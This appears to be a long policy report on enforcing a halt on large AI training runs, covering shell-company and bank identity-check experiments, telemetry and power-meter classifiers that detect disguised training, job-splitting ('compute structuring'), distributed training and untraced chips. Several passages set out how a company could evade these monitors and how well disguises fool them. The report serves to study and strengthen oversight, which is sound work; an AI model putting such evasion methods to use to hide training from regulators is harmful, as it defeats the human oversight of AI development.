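Laws are weak evidence of what businesses do when a dubious customer writes to them. The best evidence comes from *Global Shell Games*, in which Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested the firms that set up and sell shell companies. FATF's standards require that the authorities can find out who owns such a company, which in practice means the seller must ask for proof of identity.

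The researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, asking what it would cost to set up a company and which identity documents the firm needed. They assigned different versions of the email at random, so any difference in the replies came from the wording. In the ordinary version, the consultant lived in a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. In another, the consultant worked in government procurement in a country with a reputation for corruption. In a third, the consultant worked for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia and came from a country that people associate with terrorism.

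A firm complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo document, such as a passport. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. The researchers also worked out how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, to get an offer with no identification at all:

| Where the firms were | Approaches needed | Share of approaches that succeeded |
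|---|---|---|
| Tax havens | 25.2 | 4% |
| Developing countries | 12 | 8% |
| Developed countries | 7.8 | 13% |
| United States (separate sample) | 10.9 | 9% |

Tax havens, which rich countries often accuse of secrecy, did best. The American figure looks better than the average for developed countries only because 77% of the American emails went unanswered. Of the American firms that answered, 41.5% asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Only ten American replies met the full standard. Many of the unanswered emails had gone to law firms. Specialist incorporation services replied far more often, and Kenya was the only country where an untraceable company was easier to get than from these services. More than 90% of the firms that had ignored every email also ignored a harmless one asking whether they were still in business, so their silence was not caution.

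The firms were supposed to take more care with risky customers, but in the international sample the consultant who looked corrupt got an offer without identification 8.9% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the ordinary consultant. The rate fell to 5.4% for the consultant with apparent links to terrorism, which is better but still a weak barrier. At the international sample's average rate of 8.4%, someone who wrote to 30 firms would have about a 93% chance of getting at least one such offer.

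But supervision seems to make a difference. In eight countries and territories, including Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas, no firm offered an untraceable company. Several places that license and regulate these firms had nearly perfect records. A related article by Allred, Findley and colleagues found that firms in tax havens also responded to reminders of international law.

Stricter laws elsewhere have not obviously helped. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after many countries had tightened their rules on ownership. Offers without identification rose from 8.7% of approaches to 10%, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The second list of firms differed from the first, so the decline may not be real, but there is no sign of progress. The researchers suggest one reason may be that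 new public registers of owners did not verify entries, such as one in Britain's register for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. The American register that Egan and Heim hoped would expose shell companies has since lost most of its purpose, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

A shell company also needs a bank account to pay for its chips, which should give banks a second chance to catch it. For *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), researchers formed real shell companies and asked banks around the world for accounts. According to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), they used 12 companies and contacted 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries. The banks barely distinguished between risky and harmless customers. They were no more receptive to a company with $30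 million in revenue than to one with $500,000, so greed does not explain their behaviour well. Findley and colleagues think banks may simply follow routines. About a third of the replies that asked for documents did not specify that these had to identify the beneficial owner, so a hired representative's passport might have been enough.

A company evading a halt could probably buy an untraceable company, open an account for it and present genuine papers to a cloud provider. The provider's check would then be only as reliable as the checks made by the firms that had already dealt with the purchased company.

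### How much bank checks catch

Bank KYC has been running for decades, and most assessments of it are unfavourable. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities seized or froze much less than 1% of illicit flows (UN News, 2011). An official from the same office still put the share below 1% in 2023 (CND Blog, 2023). Egan and Heim cite an industry estimate that financial-crime compliance cost $274 billion worldwide in 2022, about seventeen times the $16 billion that 1% of $1.6 trillion would be.

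That comparison is unfair to the banks in some ways. Much criminal money never passes through an account that a bank could have refused, and checks may deter crimes that nobody counts. Seizure also depends on police and courts, and INTERPOL's *Critical measures needed to fight money laundering and terrorist financing* reports that almost 80% of countries rate low or moderate at recovering assets. But *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) reviewed the wider evidence and found no sign that laundering was declining or becoming harder or more expensive, though it did find that the system helps the authorities enforce the law against criminal enterprises. KYC records may therefore be more useful for building a case than for stopping the offence, whereas a halt depends more on prevention.

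Large banks have also failed to do the checks. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and faced more than $3 billion in penalties, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026). Regulators also capped the assets the bank could manage. They could similarly cap the number of chips a careless cloud provider may operate, which would probably worry the provider more than a fine.

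Compute should be easier to police than money. Far fewer companies can rent out a thousand H100s than can open a bank account. A training run lasts for days or weeks, while a payment takes seconds, and the chips stay in the provider's own building throughout. But a system that missed most laundering could still be worth having, because each laundered payment does limited harm. If a single forbidden model could do enormous damage, a halt would need a success rate far higher than any bank regulator has achieved.

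### Developers that own their chips

The companies best able to train a very powerful model may not need a cloud provider. Google and Meta, for example, have their own data centres, so there is no outside customer to identify. Heim and colleagues would treat a company that supplies its own researchers as a compute provider, with the same duties to keep records and report. That would close the legal gap, but the company would be reporting on itself, and its reports would be of little use unless outside auditors could test them.

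Close partnerships raise a milder version of the problem. OpenAI has long trained on Microsoft's computers, and Anthropic on Amazon's and Google's, and all three suppliers have invested in the developers they serve. They know who these customers are without an identity check. But each supplier would lose revenue and perhaps part of its investment by reporting its customer, so a regulator should not rely on suppliers to report violations voluntarily.

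Identity checks would therefore be most effective against companies large enough to break a limit but too small to own the chips they would need, or companies that want to keep a forbidden run off their own premises.

### Resellers and careless providers

A reseller may rent chips in bulk and sublet them to its own customers, so that the chips' owner sees only one large account. If the reseller has hundreds of honest customers, their combined use will exceed any threshold, and a forbidden run can go unnoticed in the total. The proposed American rule addressed this by requiring foreign resellers to identify their customers too. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate anyone who sublets the compute, and suggest that officials might search for undisclosed resale themselves. A simpler approach would be to hold the owner responsible for its resellers' checks, since the owner can refuse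 to supply a reseller that will not name its large customers.

A company also needs only one provider to accept its false application. Suppose that each provider wrongly accepts 5% of the false applications it receives. A company that applies to 50 providers then has a 92% chance of being accepted by at least one (1 − 0.95^50), and a company that applies to ten has a 40% chance. These figures assume that the providers decide independently and don't share information. If the first provider to refuse the company told all the others, the company might get only one or two attempts under each false identity. Egan and Heim propose this kind of sharing, which would also expose a customer that split its orders among several providers. American competition law may restrict it, so they ask the government to publish guidance. They also point to cryptographic methods that let two firms identify the customers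 they have in common without revealing the rest.

Under the MIRI draft's registration rules, a participating government would know every sizeable provider in its territory. The shell-company researchers had no official list of company sellers and had to compile one from Google searches. The government could license all of these providers and use the researchers' method of sending fake customers, testing each provider several times a year. The tests would directly measure how often identity checks fail, and providers would have to treat each odd application as a possible test. Providers in a non-party state would remain outside the system.

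### Privacy and cost

Customers trust cloud providers with trade secrets, and some providers offer "confidential computing", which uses hardware to stop even the provider from reading a customer's data. Companies therefore object that know-your-customer (KYC) rules would make their suppliers inform on them. Egan and Heim reply that the basic scheme needs only identity documents and billing records. Heim and colleagues add that European privacy law protects individuals much more than companies, and that few individuals rent compute on this scale.

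These are good replies for a high threshold, but a lower threshold would affect more people, and the owners' passports and home addresses are personal data at any threshold. A provider that also develops AI, as Google does, might learn about a rival's plans from the answers it had to collect, so it would make sense for the government or a separate compliance office to hold the statements of purpose.

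Mistaken suspicion also harms innocent customers. The University of Maryland, where Reuter works, describes a retiree who lost her bank account after a suspicious $10,000 deposit. She fought the bank for a year before a lawyer established that she was a victim of identity theft. A start-up that lost access to its chips in the middle of a lawful project might not survive a dispute that long, so a halt law should include a quick appeal.

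How much identity checks would add to the cost of a run depends almost entirely on the size at which they become mandatory. If a full investigation of a customer cost $5,000 (an illustrative figure), it would add 0.3% to the bill for a run at the MIRI training ceiling and 28% for one at the approval limit. Egan and Heim suggest a tiered system, with a light identity check for every customer and a full investigation only for large ones. For a halt, full investigations might start at around 10^23 FLOP, where they would add about 3%. Smaller runs would then get little scrutiny unless providers could detect them from the chips' activity.

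## Could training be disguised, or split into pieces too small to notice?

A customer can pass an identity check and still lie about its work. Cloud providers do not normally read a customer's code or data, but they can measure how hard its chips are working and how much data the chips exchange. Training usually produces different patterns in these measurements than other work does. A company might try to hide those patterns, divide a forbidden training run into jobs that each look harmless, or use chips that it never registered.

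### What a provider can see

Before a job starts, the provider knows how many chips the customer has reserved, which kind, for how long and with what network. Heim and colleagues point out that this information alone rules out most customers, because few ask for thousands of AI chips with fast links between them. While the job runs, the provider can also measure its power use, how busy the chips' processors and memory are, and how much data moves between the servers and to the internet. Commercial providers said in interviews that they often collect such data already to improve their services.

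The measurements differ because training, unlike inference, calculates corrections to the parameters and applies them. In a large run, the chips combine their corrections before each update, so they exchange data at regular intervals.

| Measurement | Large training run | Serving customers | Scientific simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load on the chips | High and steady | Rises and falls with demand | Often high and steady |
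| Traffic between servers | Heavy and rhythmic | Usually lighter and less regular | Depends on the program |
| Traffic with the internet | Little | Constant small messages | Little |
| Number format | Few digits | Few digits | Usually more digits |

A simulation can look like training in the first three rows. But most simulations need more precise numbers than AI does, and counters on the chip can show which number format a job uses.

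None of these signs is conclusive by itself, so researchers train classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort jobs by type. Heim and colleagues cite one that reached 95% accuracy on data from a computing centre at MIT, but they warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs a year, of which ten are forbidden. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of the honest jobs would produce about 500 false alarms and at most ten real ones. That many false alarms would be acceptable if the provider responds to each alarm by questioning the customer, but not if it responds by cutting the customer off.

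### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer updates the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. This is training, but *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* notes that much of it is inference, because the model has to generate the attempts.

Since generating a token takes two FLOP per parameter and training on it takes six, a developer that trains on every token the model generates spends a quarter of its compute on generation:

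2 ÷ (2 + 6) = 25%

Developers can also discard most of the attempts and train only on the most useful ones. If they keep a tenth, the training cost per generated token falls to 0.6 FLOP per parameter, and generation makes up most of the work:

2 ÷ (2 + 0.6) = 77%

Chips generating a model's attempts at training tasks do the same calculation as chips answering customers, so their power use and load look much the same. If the company rents the computers, the provider can check whether the text is going to outside users, as a real chatbot's would. If the company owns them, auditors could re-run a sample of the jobs it has declared and compare the results.

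A halt law would also have to state that generation counts towards the size of a run. If it counted only the updates, a run of 10^24 FLOP in the second example would appear in the records as 2.3 × 10^23, less than a quarter of the MIRI ceiling.

This problem may grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become too alike technically for regulators to rely on the distinction between them. A company can also get better answers from an existing model, without further training, by spending more compute on each one. That would not breach a ban on training, but it would make the ban less effective.

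### Tests against disguised training

The harder question is whether a classifier still works when the customer is trying to fool it. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

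They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier on the results. It caught every kind of disguise it had been trained on. It averaged 92% against new kinds, and it did worst against disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier, catching between 43% and 87% of them. A regulator therefore has good reason to keep its classifier secret and change it often. Disguises spread over several chips were easier to catch than those on one chip, which is encouraging because a run near the ceiling needs many chips.

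These results depend on the chips' readings being genuine. A customer renting chips has little control over what the chips report to the provider, but a company that owns its chips could falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that the inspector would need tamper-resistant, digitally signed readings from such a company's chips.

An external meter avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples of ordinary work from 17 AI models and 25 other programs. Their classifier used only the current to separate training, inference and non-AI work, with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The most recognisable part of training was the weight update, which causes a brief, deep dip in power.

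They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. After training on the other disguises, the classifier caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, but adding a test for the power dip raised this to at least 98%. All measurements came from one chip, and a determined company would try more than four disguises.

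An inspector can learn what permitted work looks like and investigate anything else, without having to guess in advance how training might be disguised. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on an H200 GPU, using a monitor built from recordings of the GPU's current while it was idle or doing inference. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

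If each chip gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a thousand chips would give about 114 an hour. An inspector would therefore have to ignore alarms from single chips and wait for many chips to behave oddly at once, as they would in a large run. The method also fails if a company trains a model while the inspector is making the initial recording of its "permitted" work, because the monitor will then treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors can check the monitor by running known training, but Kimpson found that this check could miss the problem when the recording contained only a little training.

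Metering individual chips would also mean installing and guarding a lot of equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a single meter on a building's power supply. In a typical large training run, the chips all switch between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with each cycle. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

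Only one of the eight disguises tested seriously weakened the method. In its most effective form, 13% of runs were still undetected after a day, but the company needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. Another form needed 267% more and hid less. These results are promising, but they come from simulated data centres, and nobody has yet repeated them with a meter on a real one. The method also does not detect training in which the chips do not work in step. Equipment that smooths a building's power demand, which an operator might install to help the electricity grid, could hide the rhythm too. The inspector would then need a meter closer to the chips.

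The extra cost of a disguise would not deter a company by itself. With the slowdowns that Gargiulo and Kulp measured, a run at the MIRI ceiling on a thousand rented H100s would take 41 to 95 days instead of 29, and cost $2.4 million to $5.7 million instead of $1.8 million. The added cost is trivial if the model is worth $10 billion. The delay matters more because it gives inspectors more time to find the run. If they had a 5% chance of finding it each week, stretching it from 29 days to 95 would raise their overall chance from 19% to 50%. But a good disguise would also lower the weekly chance, so it might still make the company less likely to be caught overall.

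### Volkswagen's emissions software

A company can deceive a regulator for years with a product that meets the rules only during tests, as Volkswagen did. From 2009 it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test, in which a car stands on rollers and follows a set pattern of speeds while its steering wheel hardly moves. When the software detected these conditions, it ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

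Researchers exposed this fraud by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions in ordinary driving, and expected the American versions to be clean. The engineers drove the cars on public roads with portable instruments on board. They reported in May 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

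California's regulator then ran its own tests. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars, but they still failed. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

Volkswagen could cheat because it knew what the test looked like. A company would have a similar opportunity if inspectors visited on a schedule or checked its chips only at agreed times. Continuous metering and unannounced inspections are much harder to fool in this way. The regulators also had leverage over Volkswagen because it needed their permission to sell next year's cars. Under a halt, permission to operate a large cluster could provide the same leverage.

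The Volkswagen case is discouraging in other respects. The deception lasted six years even though anyone could buy one of the cars and measure its exhaust. Outsiders cannot put a meter on a private data centre without permission, and a forbidden training run may be over in a month.

### Splitting a run into smaller jobs

A company could also split training into jobs too small to attract attention. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and criminals avoid the reports by making several smaller deposits, a practice called structuring. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) applies the term to computing and describes three forms. A company can run the jobs one after another, each starting from the parameters that the last one produced. It can run them at the same time under several accounts, which periodically share their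 corrections to the parameters. Or it can disguise training as another kind of computing.

Their detection method depends on five assumptions. The first is that fewer than ten providers can host the largest runs. The next three are that those providers record the compute, duration and network traffic of every job, know who their customers are, and share records of large jobs with one another or with a regulator. The last is that the customer wants its model within about 18 months, because a slower run would produce an outdated model.

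The method has four steps:

1. The provider asks the customer what each job is for. If the customer says training, the job counts as training.
2. For any other job, the provider compares the total compute, the speed of computation and the traffic between servers with set limits. A job that reaches all three counts as training, and a job that reaches one or two counts as possible training. The provider ignores a job below all three.
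3. The provider or regulator adds up the customer's remaining jobs over every possible period. It combines jobs that ran in sequence, then jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and then both kinds together.
4. If a combined total reaches the legal compute threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years, officials inspect the customer.

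Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a training job can only add activity to it, because the training still needs the same compute. This is convincing for total compute but less so for speed and network traffic, since a company can train more slowly or use methods that exchange less data.

For the second step, Seferis and Fist suggest limiting single jobs to a hundredth of the legal threshold, or 10^24 FLOP for a threshold of 10^26. Under the MIRI ceiling, the same ratio would give a limit of 10^22 FLOP. A company could then run jobs just below 10^22, and the provider would leave them out of the sum unless it noticed their speed or traffic. A limit of 10^20 would be safer. That is only about 70 chip-hours, or $175 of rental, so the records would include nearly every customer that rents AI chips. But adding up billing records takes little work, and officials would investigate only the largest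 totals.

Suppose a developer controls five shell companies. Each company rents chips from two providers and runs 12 jobs with each provider, for 120 jobs in all. Every job uses 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP, slightly less than the amount that needs approval under the MIRI draft.

| How officials add up the jobs | Largest total (FLOP) | Share of the 10^24 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Each job separately | 9.5 × 10^21 | 1% |
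| Each customer at each provider | 1.14 × 10^23 | 11% |
| Each customer at all providers | 2.28 × 10^23 | 23% |
| Each beneficial owner at all providers | 1.14 × 10^24 | 114% |

The developer crosses the ceiling only in the last row. The published method adds up jobs by customer, so it would stop at the third row and miss the run. Enforcing a halt would require adding up jobs by beneficial owner, and the shell-company experiments showed how easily an owner can stay hidden. Officials could look for other links between the accounts, such as a shared payment source or logins from the same place. If the jobs form one run, the company also has to move a large file of parameters from each job to the next, and the providers' traffic records may show these transfers.

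A total above the ceiling would justify an inspection but would not prove a breach. A university with many research groups might run 120 unrelated jobs. It could show what each one produced, while a company that had split up a single run would have trouble inventing 120 separate results.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails if a company can train several parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end. The jobs would then exchange too little data for the third step to connect them. Researchers have done this with small models, but Seferis and Fist did not know whether it would work at the largest scale. A plain total for each owner, as in the example, would still include those jobs, but it would also raise more false alarms.

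A low ceiling would also require the regulator to collect records from every provider that can supply a thousand H100s, and there are many more than ten. The speed test would become very sensitive too. At 40% utilisation, about 27 H100s working continuously reach 10^24 FLOP in three years, so officials would have to inspect any customer that rented that many on a long contract. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect only a few companies to face inspection, but with a low ceiling many more would.

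Since 1986, the United States has made it a crime to split cash transactions to keep a bank from reporting them, even if the money was earned legally. If a halt law treated compute the same way, prosecutors could charge a company for deliberately dividing its jobs to avoid the approval rule, without having to prove that it finished a forbidden model.

### Training spread over many small sites

A company with its own chips could try the same thing with hardware. Rahman finds that training spread over clusters below the registration limit is feasible but costs more than training in one place. The MIRI draft forbids this, because it treats chips that work on the same job as a single cluster wherever they are. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that a ban may be hard to enforce, because inspectors who found one small site might not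 be able to show that it belonged to a larger network.

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and by how much they would burden everyone else. The ratings for private groups are the relevant ones for corporate evasion.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
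| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These are one researcher's judgements rather than measurements, but the reasons for them are mostly persuasive. Slower internet connections would hamper a company whose sites had to exchange data, but the government would have to slow households and ordinary businesses too. Monitoring traffic is less intrusive but achieves little, because nearly all traffic is encrypted and the company need not send unusual amounts.

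A chip registry is especially useful here because training over many sites takes more chips for the same result, and the more chips a company needs, the harder it is to obtain them all without leaving a record. Location checks would strengthen the registry. A trusted computer sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres. If many chips stopped replying, officials would know something was wrong. Existing chips lack this feature, and manufacturers can add it only to those with suitable built-in software. Older chips without it would remain a gap in the checks until they wore out.

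The memory limit addresses a weakness in rules that measure only speed. During training, the chips' memory has to hold the model and the data needed to update it. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay under a speed limit and still hold a large model. Rahman proposes that any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, should also have to register. A company that stayed below this limit would have to train a smaller model or divide one model among several sites, and both waste compute. For a model of the same quality, it would need about five times as many sites, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50% more. MIRI had earlier written that the cost would nearly double.

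This is why the current MIRI draft counts memory as well as speed. The memory limit would affect few honest users, because ordinary research workstations and most single servers have much less memory. The extra cost probably wouldn't stop a company already willing to break the law, but with five times as many sites, it would have five times as many leases and electricity accounts to explain, and more technicians who might inform on it. The estimate is for a run ten times the MIRI ceiling, and the limit would probably hinder smaller models less, because they need less memory.

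Inspections at short notice have a precedent in nuclear arms control. The New START treaty, in force from 2011, allowed the United States and Russia each to inspect the other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year. One visit could expose a whole network if inspectors found records of the other sites. But with newer methods, training can continue after a site is lost, and the company could clear out the other sites once it learned of the first visit. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation. Within a participating country, police with search warrants could do that more easily than international inspectors.

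Financial investigators would look for companies that have bought more chips, power and floor space than their declared business needs. Rahman argues that investigators could detect split purchases of hardware much as banks detect split deposits. That comparison is not very reassuring, because the authorities recover so little laundered money. But chips are easier to trace than cash, since few companies sell them in quantity and the sellers keep invoices. Financial investigation would work best against projects that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A training run near the MIRI ceiling costs far less, and the spending might look like that of any growing technology firm.

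### Finding chips that nobody has registered

Most of these measures assume that officials know where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems: stopping registered facilities from doing forbidden work, stopping new chips from going to unregistered places, and finding existing chips that owners have hidden. For each problem, it examines whether enforcement would still work if the forbidden amount of compute became smaller.

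They expect registered facilities and the supply of new chips to remain manageable. Inspectors can monitor every chip in a registered facility and, as a last resort, switch off the power. New chips come from very few factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and ASML makes the essential manufacturing machines. Governments could track or stop these firms' output.

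The search for hidden chips fails first, because a smaller facility gives off weaker signs and resembles many more ordinary buildings. For each facility size, the table shows what an observer might notice and how long the chips would take to reach the MIRI ceiling at 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible signs | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a small building | 3 days |
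| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive; fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can find most unconcealed facilities above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection quickly becomes much harder below that size. The figure rests on a single analysis, in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than the program did, but a company that deliberately hid its chips could also be harder to detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

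Even the optimistic figure for what satellites can reliably find, about 10,000 H100s, is far too high to enforce the MIRI draft. A month-long training run at the draft's ceiling needs only about a thousand, and the registration limit is 16. Electricity records would help a little, since a participating government, unlike a foreign inspector, can order its own power companies to hand them over. But between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw at least one megawatt, as do many hospitals, cold stores and factories. A company could also stay out of those records by generating its own power.

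Sales records look more useful. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15%. Knowing the owner may be enough to start with when a government is dealing with its own companies, because it can order the owner to say where the chips are and send someone to count them. If 1,000 chips are missing, the owner has to explain what happened to them.

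The other 4.5 million chips are harder to trace. About 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or to owners that Epoch AI could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million untraced. If companies evading the halt obtained one in a hundred of that million, they would have 10,000 chips. If those chips were about as fast as H100s, they would be enough for ten runs at the MIRI ceiling every month.

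If governments controlled the supply of new chips, they would need only one thorough search for hidden chips, when the halt began. But a company that expected a halt could buy chips beforehand through a shell company or resell them on paper to a firm it controlled. Governments should therefore collect sales records before they announce a halt, while buyers still have little reason to hide what they own.

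## Could research and safety exemptions shelter forbidden work?

A company might find it easier to do forbidden work openly and claim an exemption than to hide a training run from inspectors by disguising or splitting it. Any halt that governments are likely to accept would exempt some work, and companies' lawyers would study the wording of the exemptions closely.

Safety research has the best claim to an exemption, because a halt is partly meant to give researchers time for it. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their halt only after researchers have solved problems for years in a row in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Medical AI has obvious public benefits. Letting companies serve existing models avoids cutting off their customers and gives the companies an income while they comply.

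The same experiment can serve both safety and capability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. Researchers developed the method partly for safety, because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not define in a rule. It also made models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. If a halt with a safety exemption had begun a few years earlier, that work would probably have qualified for the exemption.

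The overlap also affects what companies publish. The researcher Daniel Tan guessed in May 2026 that AI labs have alignment findings they can never release because the findings reveal too much about how they train their models. If that is right, a regulator who reviewed a lab's safety research would also see some of its most valuable trade secrets.

### Why research matters when large runs have stopped

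If researchers keep finding better methods, runs within the permitted limit will produce increasingly powerful models. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a run at their ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would, after three years, produce a model that would take 27 times as much compute to train today. After about five years and eight months, it would match the largest runs of 2025. The limit on unregistered chips would weaken at the same rate. To give the same protection, it would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to fewer than two after two years, and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues point out that governments would eventually have to monitor consumers' computers. That may be impossible, and Scher and colleagues consider it wrong in any case.

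Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given ability 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Officials can prepare for a steady trend but may have little warning of a jump. Researchers might also find an approach that needs far less compute than current methods, and limits on chips would then achieve little.

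The software overhang, meaning improvements not yet used in a large run, could also grow very large. At the old rate of threefold a year, five years of progress would make a given amount of compute 243 times (3^5) as effective.

That figure is probably too high. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and that the benefit of several of the most important advances depended on scale. Researchers who could not run large tests would accumulate ideas without knowing which were good.

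Scher also guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress fell in proportion, 10% of the effort would yield an improvement of about 12% a year (3^0.1 ≈ 1.12), or 73% over five years, instead of 243-fold. Progress would probably fall by less than effort, because the remaining researchers would choose the most promising ideas. Even so, the difference is large enough to justify some restriction on research, provided that companies cannot continue it under an exemption.

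### How existing texts draw the line

The MIRI draft has separate exemptions for training and for research. Its technical agency may authorise training for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the agency's head considers safe, unless a member of the governing council vetoes it. These exemptions can cover runs above the 10^24 ceiling, under supervision. The agency can presume approval for smaller runs that would normally need it.

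The research rules depend on what the work achieves rather than why a company does it. They restrict four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or getting around the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The agency sorts restricted research into "controlled" work, which may continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" work, which nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish. Research for specific applications such as drug discovery or climate modelling is unrestricted as long as it does not advance general AI abilities. Safety research has no blanket exemption, so a new alignment technique that also made general-purpose training much more effective would be restricted.

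The draft's list of approved techniques for runs above 10^22 FLOP supports these rules. A company might secretly invent a better method, but it could not openly use the method in a run of that size. The list is less effective against improvements that need no training. A program that lets an existing model plan its work, use other software and check its own answers may be only a few hundred lines long, and the draft's restriction on training methods does not clearly cover it.

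The EU AI Act has much broader exemptions. Article 2 exempts AI systems and models that a developer creates and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A developer must still notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10^25 FLOP.

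These exclusions make sense in a law that mainly regulates products, because a model that never leaves the laboratory cannot give a customer bad advice. If a halt included the same exclusions, they would exempt almost everything the halt is meant to stop. A company could train a model of any size, call it research and postpone the launch until the halt ended.

### Defining "capabilities activities"

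In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) define the term for laws or voluntary commitments that limit the compute companies use to improve AI. They wanted a definition that reasonable experts would mostly agree on, and that would let a limit slow progress even if companies relabelled their work to avoid it.

Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all these requirements. Westover and Sheffield still exclude some activities, so that companies can spend the rest of their compute on safety and outsiders can use the models and learn what the models can do. The exclusions cover outside access, "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If officials found the definition too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping one or both of the "narrow" exclusions.

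Some proposals count some harmless work as capabilities research to avoid missing work that speeds up AI. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, similarly count any compute that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Their definition includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and using models inside the company for any of these purposes. They concede that there are many edge cases.

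Four invented projects show where the difficulties lie.

A team uses 200 H100s for a week to look for signs of lying in an existing model's internal activity. It trains only a small detector and leaves the model unchanged. This is a good example of narrow safety work. If the company later trained the model with the detector's scores as a reward, officials would have to classify that training as a separate job.

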